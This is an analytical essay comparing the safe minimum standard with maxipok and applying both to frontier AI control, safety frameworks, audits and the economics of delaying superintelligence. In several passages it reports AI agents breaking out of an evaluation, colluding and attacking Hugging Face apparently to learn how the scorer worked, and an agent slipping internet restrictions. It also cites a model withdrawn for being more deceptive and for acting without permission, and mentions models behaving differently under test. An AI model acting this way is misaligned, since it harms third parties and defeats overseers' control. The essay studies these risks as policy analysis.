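Conservationists apply the safe minimum standard to one resource at a time. If a government protects a hundred species and each has a 97 percent chance of surviving, it should expect to lose three and keep the other 97. The same approach would be reckless with existential risks, because if humanity faced ten independent dangers and accepted a 3 percent risk from each, its chance of escaping all of them would be 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. A safe minimum standard for human survival would therefore have to limit the total risk across all dangers and over time, whereas maxipok already combines every danger into one probability.

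Who pays for safety also matters. A philanthropist who follows maxipok can spend a whole fortune on preventing catastrophe, and other people will still run schools and hospitals. A government that chose C would take 30 percent of income from people who might object. Bostrom explains that those people would probably spend too little on safety if left to themselves, because most of the benefits go to people not yet born, who would pay "astronomical sums" for protection if they could. Even a world state would capture only a small part of the benefits. This is a good reason to spend more than present voters would choose, but it doesn't settle how much anyone may make them pay.

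A society that meets the safe minimum standard can turn to other things. *Safety first* in farming works the same way. *Production Under Uncertainty* describes a smallholder who does not gamble until he meets his safety condition, and then plants a riskier mix of crops the more resources he has. Under maxipok, no level of risk is low enough to justify turning to other things. The effort to reduce risk may still end, since Bostrom expects most of the danger to be over once humanity has reached technological maturity in good condition.

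### Internal and external limits on precaution

Any rule that puts safety first needs a limit, or people could use it to justify almost any restriction. The safe minimum standard limits the burden that precautions can place on people now. Maxipok sets no limit on that burden, but its definition of existential catastrophe does restrict precautions. The definition includes permanent stagnation, so a precaution that might stop progress forever is itself an existential risk.

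Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that C's world authority becomes a permanent regime that blocks all new technology. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and chemical control of people's brains could make such a regime impossible to overthrow. C's chance of an OK outcome is then 0.985 × 0.99, or about 0.975, which is lower than B's, so maxipok favours B. It would still favour B if the chance of such a regime were only slightly above half a percent.

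Bostrom makes the same point about real policies. He warns that, without adequate safeguards, coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world would create "very significant existential risks" of its own. He also thinks leaders could exploit speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could raise the total risk. The cost of a precaution can also matter under maxipok if it raises existential risk. If losing 30 percent of income made a fatal war one percentage point more likely, C would again be more dangerous than B.

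But this internal limit gives little protection to people alive now. Suppose C's authority were certain to dissolve after a century and leave no lasting harm. Maxipok would favour C even if everyone lived in poverty until then, because a century of poverty is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom writes that a temporary fall in welfare might be well worth accepting for a slightly more efficient use of resources in the long run, and that on this scale a delay of several million years is "brief". The ceiling in the safe minimum standard rules out such a sacrifice.

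The ceiling has the opposite weakness, because it can allow a precaution that is cheap now but harmful later. If C cost only 2 percent of income, the standard would favour it over B, despite the lasting harm and the chance of a permanent regime. Governments could correct this by adding a second standard for political freedom, but they would then need a way to choose when no option met both.

The internal limit also depends on a debatable judgment about stagnation. If people lived happily on Earth for another billion years but never reached technological maturity, their history would rank no better under maxipok than extinction next year. Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one. Maxipok cannot reflect this because it depends only on whether a catastrophe happens, just as Roy's farmer does not distinguish between missing his target by $100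 and by $700.

### Sustainable states and sustainable trajectories

Bostrom's view of stagnation also leads him to a different idea of sustainability. The safe minimum standard protects a state that can last, such as a lake with a healthy stock of trout. Bostrom thinks humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than aim directly at a state it could stay in for some time. A sustainable trajectory is a course of development with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

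Bostrom thinks humanity is in a temporary phase, like a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for years or drift in space for a very long time, but in mid-air it is burning fuel and cannot stay where it is. Suppose it has 100 tonnes of fuel left. If it burns one tonne a second, it can hover for 100 seconds before it crashes. If it burns two tonnes a second, it can escape Earth's gravity in 45 seconds. Only the faster burn saves the rocket, even though hovering looks more sustainable because the fuel lasts longer. Bostrom's point is that slowing down is not always safer for humanity either.

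The two ideas can conflict in ordinary conservation. Suppose a town depends on an aquifer. If it pumps heavily for ten years, it can pay for a desalination plant and will never need the aquifer again, but the water will fall into the critical zone before the plant is ready. Under the safe minimum standard, the town should pump less unless that costs too much. Someone who judges the trajectory might advise heavy pumping if the plant is very likely to work. That advice is reasonable if the town values the aquifer only for its water, but much less so if the aquifer feeds a spring with the only population of a rare snail, because the plant cannot replace the snail.

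Bostrom does not recommend developing every technology as fast as possible, because humanity may need technology, insight and coordination to grow in a particular order. He also admits that humanity differs from the rocket, because engineers can calculate the best rate at which to burn fuel, but nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

Trajectories are hard to use in public policy because officials cannot measure whether civilisation is heading towards safety in the way they can count the trout in a lake. A developer can always claim that damage done today will help civilisation reach safety later. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's view of humanity as a whole therefore has reason to keep fixed standards for particular lakes and species.

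### Can either rule be reduced to the other?

Removing the cost ceiling from the safe minimum standard leaves Ciriacy-Wantrup's rule without its cost clause, which is still different from maxipok. In the original example, this rule favours B because B is the cheapest option that is safe enough. It would favour B even if B cost 29 percent of income, because C costs 30.

The choice of B at 29 percent is also odd because no fixed penalty for catastrophe would justify it. A is best if the penalty is below about 353 percent of income, and C is best if it is higher. Arzac shows that a cap can lead to such choices. A defender of the standard could reply that the ceiling normally prevents them, since nobody would consider 29 percent a tolerable cost.

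The safe minimum standard would become maxipok only if governments also set *α* at zero and took the least risky option when none is perfectly safe, as in Roumasset's rule. With no ceiling, Roumasset's rule selects A if *α* is at least 10 percent, B if it is between 2 and 10 percent, and C if it is below 2 percent. The main difference between the safe minimum standard and maxipok is therefore whether any risk above zero is low enough. Maxipok is satisficing only about outcomes, while the safe minimum standard is also satisficing about their *probability*.

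The safe minimum standard also cannot be reduced to maxipok for local losses. A government that maximised a fish species' chance of survival would keep spending on it after the risk was already tiny, which defenders of the standard never proposed.

A rule to maximise each species' chance of survival may be impossible to follow when there are two species to protect. Suppose two fish need water from the same river. If they share it equally, each has a 97 percent chance of survival. If one gets all the water, its chance rises to 99 percent and the other's falls to 50 percent. The government can meet a standard of 97 percent for both, but it cannot maximise both chances at once. It could maximise the expected number of surviving species instead, but that would mean trading one species off against another. Maxipok avoids this problem because humanity has only one future to protect.

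Bostrom's reason for maximising, the enormous value of the human future, does not apply to fish either. He does consider a loss of biodiversity that affects nothing else people care about. He thinks people have a reason to prevent such a loss if they are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake but sure that losing it would not be good. In the dam example, that reason is enough to justify saving the fish if protection is free, but not to decide whether $8 million is too much to pay.

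## Where would each rule draw the line for frontier AI?

A safe minimum standard for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) could protect people's ability to correct these systems or shut them down. Under maxipok, losing that ability matters only if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Nobody seems to have written a safe minimum standard for AI, but one can adapt Ciriacy-Wantrup's method for soils and forests and compare the result with the rules that AI developers already follow.

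### Building a standard for AI

A government using his method would first name what must not be lost. Control over AI systems is a good candidate, because people who still have it can repair most other mistakes. If a system gives bad medical advice, they can retrain it or switch it off. OpenAI names something similar in *People must remain in control of the future*, its statement of November 30, 2026. The company wants to preserve "humanity's control over its own future", and would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender that control. The statement doesn't mention conservation economics, so the parallel is an inference.

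The critical zone would be the range in which people may be unable to regain control at an acceptable cost. Suppose a power company lets AI agents run its grid. In the first year, its engineers can switch the agents off and take over within an hour. Five years later, many of the engineers have left, and taking over would cause blackouts costing $2 billion. After ten years, nobody knows how to run the grid by hand, and relearning would cost $50 billion, more than people would pay to be rid of the agents. The off switch still works, but the loss of control is economically irreversible, like the loss of the trout once rescuing them cost more than they were worth.

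Control could also disappear much faster. If an agent copied itself onto computers its developer couldn't find, people might be unable to switch it off, however much they spent. How close a system is to the critical zone therefore depends on its safeguards and how much people rely on it, as well as its capability. A very capable model on sealed-off computers may be further from the zone than a weaker one that runs a power grid.

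Control has no unit like tonnes, so a standard made up of practices would be easier to apply than a minimum quantity. OpenAI has adopted or recommended several suitable practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should train without live internet access. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists others from the company's September guidelines, such as keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and pausing a training run automatically before it causes harm. The power company would need its own practices, perhaps running the grid by hand for one day a month. It could do this without knowing exactly when its dependence would become permanent, like a forester leaving seed trees.

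### Where the analogy with conservation fails

Unlike a trout stock, which grows back when people stop fishing, control over AI does not return by itself when developers stop training. Somebody has to invent better monitors or relearn the manual skills. Research can also increase the amount of AI that people can safely manage, while a lake supports only so many trout. OpenAI accordingly wants limits on superintelligence that can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. That makes sense, but developers will be tempted to raise the limits whenever they get in the way.

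Fisheries scientists can study stocks that have collapsed, but no society has permanently lost control of its AI systems, so nobody can estimate the threshold from past cases. OpenAI suggests basing shared thresholds on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8.

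The measure has serious gaps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If operators let a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, it could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

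An AI developer builds the model, tests it, and makes money if it passes, whereas a biologist who counts trout does not create the danger to them. The tests can also be dangerous. During one, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether this happens.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it, and is not a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, AI does not fit Bishop's games against nature, in which the planner's choice has no effect on whether the disease appears. AI also differs from those games because rival developers react to one another. A standard for AI therefore has to govern what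 developers do, and it has to bind enough of them that the careful ones don't fall behind.

### Capability thresholds and Astra

Developers' safety frameworks usually tie safeguards to what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that early frameworks combined capability tests with conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) calls its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

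Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, partly because Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

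Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted people to stay out of the critical zone altogether, whereas OpenAI allows itself to develop and release a model at its Critical level if the safeguards are strong enough. The company concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and planned a release with restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

The framework still has something in common with the safe minimum standard. OpenAI acted before it was sure about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks before the designation, cited the preliminary evidence as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. OpenAI also judged whether the model was safe enough without putting a price on the damage a cyberattack might do, but it gave no figure for the risk it considers low enough.

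The published test results do not establish whether Astra is safe enough. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including automatic classifiers that screen for abuse, but the calculation shows why a standard could not rely on refusals alone.

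A good alignment result for one model may also not carry over to the next. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably acts as people intend, but then withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the new model was more deceptive about its actions and more likely to go ahead without permission. A framework that requires new safeguards only when capability rises could miss a decline in alignment.

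OpenAI's November proposal is closer to a safe minimum standard. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be uncontrollable if nobody could understand it. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show monitorability, meaning that monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Suppose the standard requires monitors to catch at least 950 of 1,000 planted violations. If they catch only 900 with a new model, its developer would have to stop, even if nobody can say what harm the model might do.

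Monitorability is part of what people need to stay in control, while a capability threshold only indicates how much protection they need. But neither would reveal the power company's problem, because every model it uses could pass every test while the engineers who could replace the agents retire. A standard for control would also have to cover the organisations that depend on AI, just as Ciriacy-Wantrup looked at property rights and taxes as well as soil.

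### Safety cases and audits

In some industries, a company has to argue that its system is safe before using it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

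OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026). (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities add complexity, making AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

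The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review procedure. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This resembles Randall and Farmer's special inquiry, although the connection is again an inference. Requiring every reviewer to agree is stricter than requiring five votes for an exemption, as the Endangered Species Committee does, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model.

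According to The Indian Express, the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before outside release. thezvi doubts that the safety-case proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put developers far ahead of where they are now.

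Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an act, signed in July 2026, that makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The yearly audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, each large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publishes a framework for managing them. An auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow that framework. The audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its promises, but a developer with weak thresholds could still pass.

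The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of several things, such as evading its developer's control. The definition includes many disasters from which society would recover, but it excludes a gradual loss of control like the power company's, because that involves no single incident.

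Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any developer that needs an audit. At the end of November, Amodei proposed stronger legislation. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*, Amodei wants audits and government-approved tests that could block unsafe systems. Developers would also have to meet matching safety standards before training or deploying more capable systems. That would be closer to a safe minimum standard, because people outside a company could stop it from going ahead.

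### Existential catastrophe and lesser disasters

Maxipok has no capability threshold. People following it compare options, such as releasing a model, delaying it or never building it, by the chance that each leads to an OK outcome. For AI, the outcomes to avoid include human extinction, permanent tyranny and a world of unconscious machines.

Under maxipok, a severe disaster from which humanity can recover matters only through its effect on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack blacks out a continent for a month and kills 100,000 people. If governments respond with controls that lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, maxipok ranks the world with the attack above the world without it. This is an ugly result, but it does not mean that anyone should cause such an attack, because nobody could count on governments responding well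 and maxipok is only a rule of thumb. The safe minimum standard avoids the result if the government adds a separate standard for human life, but a standard for control alone would not count the deaths either.

The two rules also differ on control of AI. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI could correct it or shut it down at any time, which would meet a safe minimum standard for control. If the dictator used the AI to make a terrible regime permanent, the result would still be an existential catastrophe under maxipok. To rule this out, a government using the safe minimum standard would need another standard for the distribution of power.

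In the opposite case, humans permanently lose control to AI systems that go on to build a wonderful civilisation. This violates the standard for control, but it could be an OK outcome under maxipok, because Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth. The difference matters less while nobody can reliably predict what uncontrolled systems would do, because someone following maxipok would also have good reason to preserve human control as a way to correct mistakes.

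### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its publicly available models would have prevented the intrusion.

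The harm appears to have been recoverable. OpenAI contained the agents, paused some training for two weeks and rebuilt parts of its research infrastructure. People regained control and the company could bear the disruption, so the known facts do not show that control was in the critical zone, but they do show that it was less secure than OpenAI had thought. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, and the company identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20. A week's delay might matter much more if agents were trying to spread.

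If the standard is a set of practices, the intrusion breached it even if the critical zone was still far away. Similarly, a forester who is required to leave seed trees breaks the rule by cutting the last ones, even if the forest would have regrown. The practice here is to keep agents inside their test environment, and the appropriate response is to restore that practice before similar work continues.

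Under maxipok, the damage to Hugging Face hardly counts, and the intrusion matters mainly as evidence about later risk. Suppose a researcher thought there was a 30 percent chance that developers' methods of containment were fragile. The researcher expected an intrusion like this within a year with a probability of 60 percent if they were fragile and 10 percent if they were sound. After the intrusion, the chance that they are fragile is

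(0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

If fragile containment means a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe and sound containment a 1 percent risk, the intrusion raises the researcher's estimate of the total risk from 3.7 to about 7.5 percent. The intrusion revealed the extra danger rather than creating it. If developers respond with safeguards that reduce the risk under fragile containment from 10 to 4 percent, the total falls to about 3.2 percent, below the researcher's estimate before the intrusion.

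The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's response worked that well. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation, with tempting targets outside the assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But in September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The company now cuts its frontier training off from the internet entirely and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find the remaining gaps.

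Both rules therefore support better containment after the intrusion, but they could lead to different decisions about small breaches. A safety director following maxipok might accept an occasional minor breach if fixing it would take staff away from a greater danger in the next model. Under a standard that requires certain practices, every training run has to meet the requirement, and a government could make an exception only through the cost clause. The stricter approach seems better for now, since the intrusion shows that developers cannot yet tell reliably which breaches will stay minor.

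### Precaution and proposals for a ban

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence. Casar argues that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. His position is close to strict precaution, but it covers only systems beyond human control, not every system that might cause serious harm.

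Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first two reasons are versions of Sunstein's complaint that refusing to act has risks too. The first is a strong argument against a ban in one country, but a much weaker one against an international ban that inspectors could enforce. Amodei also has an obvious financial interest in continuing development. Some safety experts object that his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

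Maximin does not clearly support a ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence might cause human extinction, but it might also stop an engineered virus that would otherwise kill everyone. Extinction is then the worst outcome with or without a ban, so maximin gives no reason to prefer a ban.

Under maxipok, a ban would instead be justified if it lowered the existential risk from AI by more than it raised other existential risks, however much people now living lost by it. But it would have to be possible to lift the ban later, since permanent stagnation is also an existential catastrophe. An ordinary law meets this condition because a later legislature can repeal it, but a worldwide surveillance system that nobody could dismantle might not.

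The safe minimum standard allows developers to train and use powerful AI systems as long as this does not put human control at risk. If no developer can maintain the practices needed to keep a more capable system under human control, the standard forbids building it until one can, unless society finds the losses from waiting intolerable.

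## How much cost and delay would each rule accept to make AI safer?

Maxipok sets no limit on how long people should delay AI to make it safer, whereas the safe minimum standard's cost clause lets a society stop waiting once the losses become intolerable. No government seems to have said how large those losses would have to be, but economists have estimated how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth and longer lives, and how much they should spend to make AI safer.

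### A delay of ten million years

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. On his most conservative estimate, nearby galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But an existential catastrophe would be a greater loss, because it would also prevent all the lives that would have come after the delay.

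Suppose people could live in space for a billion years, and each year would be equally valuable. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the expected future is 900 million years. If a delay of *T* years lowers the risk to 9 percent, the expected future is 0.91 × (1 billion − *T*) years, so the delay is worthwhile if *T* is less than about 11 million. The number of lives per second does not affect the result, because it multiplies both expected values equally. By the same calculation, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by two parts in a billion.

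Bostrom noted that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people has a reason to hurry, since most of those people will otherwise die before the benefits arrive.

### Dangers that continue during a delay

Under maxipok, a delay helps only if it lowers the total risk, and other dangers continue while people wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the dangers that build up beforehand. In such a model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research reduces the risk from launch by more than the other dangers add during that year.

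Suppose launching an advanced AI today would carry a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If nuclear war, engineered viruses and other threats add a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 22 years, which raises the chance of an OK outcome from 90 to about 97 percent. If those threats add 1 percent a year, the best delay is only about one year. So someone willing in principle to wait millions of years for safer AI might choose a very short delay because of the other threats.

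*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of living with AI at its current level from the danger of each step to a higher one. If safety research makes no progress during a pause, the pause prolongs people's exposure to existing systems and leaves the danger of the next steps unchanged. A two-year pause may also delay the most advanced systems by less than two years, because computing power keeps growing while developers wait.

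A pause could also become permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. If each generation of officials in charge is fairly young and healthy, each may prefer to wait a few more decades.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or progress might become explosive when the pause ended because chips and algorithms had kept improving. The importance of these risks depends on who pauses. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause ends when its rivals catch up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. An international ban can last longer and stop rivals from overtaking, but this also makes it more likely to become permanent.

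### The interests of people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers what timing would be best for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could find cures for diseases and ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With superintelligence they would have about 1,400, because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

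(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If better medicine gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting may be better still if research is making AI safer. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about eight months if the initial risk is 20 percent and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. At the same rate of progress, the best delay is more than nine years if the initial risk is 50 percent, and zero if it is 5 percent. Very fast research shortens the best delay because it soon removes most of the risk, and very slow research often shortens it because waiting reduces the risk so little.

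These delays are probably too short, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today have decades left, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model predicts. Putting the actual death rate of about 0.76 percent into Bostrom's formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years. This overcorrects somewhat, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay would still be several years.

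In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The paper is therefore not a withdrawal of maxipok. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left that for later.

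Bostrom sums up the practical lesson of the findings, if there is one, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system with general human-level abilities, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them.

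Someone applying the safe minimum standard would have reason to slow down earlier, while the system is still well outside the critical zone. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test, so a dangerous system can do harm before anyone deploys it. A late pause is safe only if researchers can contain the system while they study it.

### The risk that faster growth could justify

Economists usually ask how much risk the benefits of AI are worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considered a planner who can use AI to raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but only by accepting a one-time risk that everyone dies. The amount of risk the planner accepts depends mainly on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the coefficient is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of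 wellbeing, and the planner accepts up to a 35 percent risk of extinction. That falls to 4.9 percent if the coefficient is 2, and 1.9 percent if it is 3.

The change is so large because, at a coefficient of 2, the wellbeing that consumption can bring has a maximum. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on the figures American policymakers use. This implies that Americans already have six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite wealth would add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that. Jones's planner would therefore accept a risk of only 7.1 percent in return for immediate infinite wealth.

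Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk at a coefficient of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. This is because a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe.

In Jones's model, giving the future much more weight can increase the risk a planner accepts. A planner who expects infinite wealth and a halved death rate then accepts a risk of up to 91 percent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. Bostrom's 2003 argument, by contrast, suggests that people who care more about later generations should accept less risk.

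Jones gets this result by comparing using AI now with never using it. If people could have the same benefits fifty years later at lower risk, a planner who cared about later generations would wait. Jones notes that delay may be best while people can still reduce the risk. Much of the difference between his result and Bostrom's therefore depends on whether the alternative to using AI now is never using it or using it later.

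Growiec and Prettner (2025) used a similar model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reached a far more cautious conclusion. They consider transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people. In their main case, it raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and the coefficient of risk aversion is 2. Their planner would build it only if the immediate risk of extinction were below about one in 100,000. If the danger kept growing as people became richer, the planner would never build it. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45 percent.

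The limit of one in 100,000 depends on how well off people are at the start. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to subsist. At a coefficient of 2, they would already have 99.998 percent of the greatest possible wellbeing, so growth could add almost nothing. Under the same assumption, a year of life is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption. Replacing this with Jones's figure of six raises the acceptable risk in their model to about 8 percent. Their paper gives good reason to be careful with AI, but the specific limit should carry little weight.

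### The price of safety

People could also make AI safer by spending money instead of delaying it. American agencies typically value saving a life at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) used this reasoning to estimate how much people should spend on safety for their own sake, giving no value to future generations.

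In Jones's model, people face a single moment of danger, typically about ten years away, and can spend part of their income until then to reduce the risk. His central case has a 1 percent risk of extinction, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on safety every year for the decade.

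Nobody knows the right values for such a model, so Jones ran it 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, and the average was 8.1 percent. In 33 percent of the runs, the best amount was nothing, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the central case, the best amount falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the effectiveness of safety research, which he assumes rather than measures.

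These estimates suggest a lower limit for intolerable costs, not the exact threshold. Bishop asked how much the present generation can fairly give up for later ones, and money people would willingly spend to protect themselves is not a sacrifice for anyone else. If Jones's average is right, Americans could each spend about $6,900 per year on safety before the cost clause could apply. If 1 percent of GDP is right, the figure is about $850. People in poorer countries could afford less, so a worldwide programme would have to divide the cost unequally.

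Maxipok gives no comparable figure, because cost matters under it only if it changes the risk.

### A two-year delay

Suppose delaying superintelligence by two years would cut the risk of human extinction from 3 to 2 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 82 million lives in expectation. But about 124 million people would die during those two years, at 170,000 deaths a day. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

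But 124 million is an upper bound, because it assumes that AI would eventually prevent every death, including those from accidents and violence. If AI would prevent fewer than about two-thirds of deaths, the delay would save more lives than it loses. Slow clinical trials would not change the figure much, because launching AI two years later would still delay the cures by two years. The delay would lead to fewer deaths if ordinary research or less dangerous AI found some of the cures in the meantime.

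The table shows how large a cut in risk would justify the delay under different assumptions. The two rows for Jones apply his 2023 model to this example, with a starting risk of 3 percent and a coefficient of 2.

| What counts | Cut in risk that justifies a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| All future lives, with a billion years ahead | 2 parts in a billion |
| Jones's model, if AI only speeds up growth | 0.3 percentage points |
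| Jones's model, if AI also halves the death rate | 1.2 percentage points |
| Lives of people now alive, if AI prevents every death | 1.5 percentage points |

**Maxipok** favours the delay unless the other dangers of those two years cancel out the gain. If they add a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the delay still reduces the total risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Maxipok would favour the delay even if an early launch that humanity survived were certain to save all 124 million people, because their deaths would not be an existential catastrophe.

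Under **cost-benefit analysis**, whether a delay is justified depends on what AI can do. In Jones's model, reducing the risk by one percentage point easily justifies the delay if AI brings only faster growth, but doesn't quite justify it if AI also halves the death rate.

Under the safe minimum standard, the decision to delay superintelligence depends on how much risk society considers safe. If the highest safe risk is 2 percent and a two-year delay would lower the risk from 3 to 2 percent, society should wait unless the cost is intolerable. If the delay would lower the risk from 2 to 1 percent, the system would already be safe enough to launch. If it would lower the risk from 10 to 9 percent, two years would be far too short to meet the standard. Maxipok treats these three cases alike because the delay removes one percentage point of risk in each.

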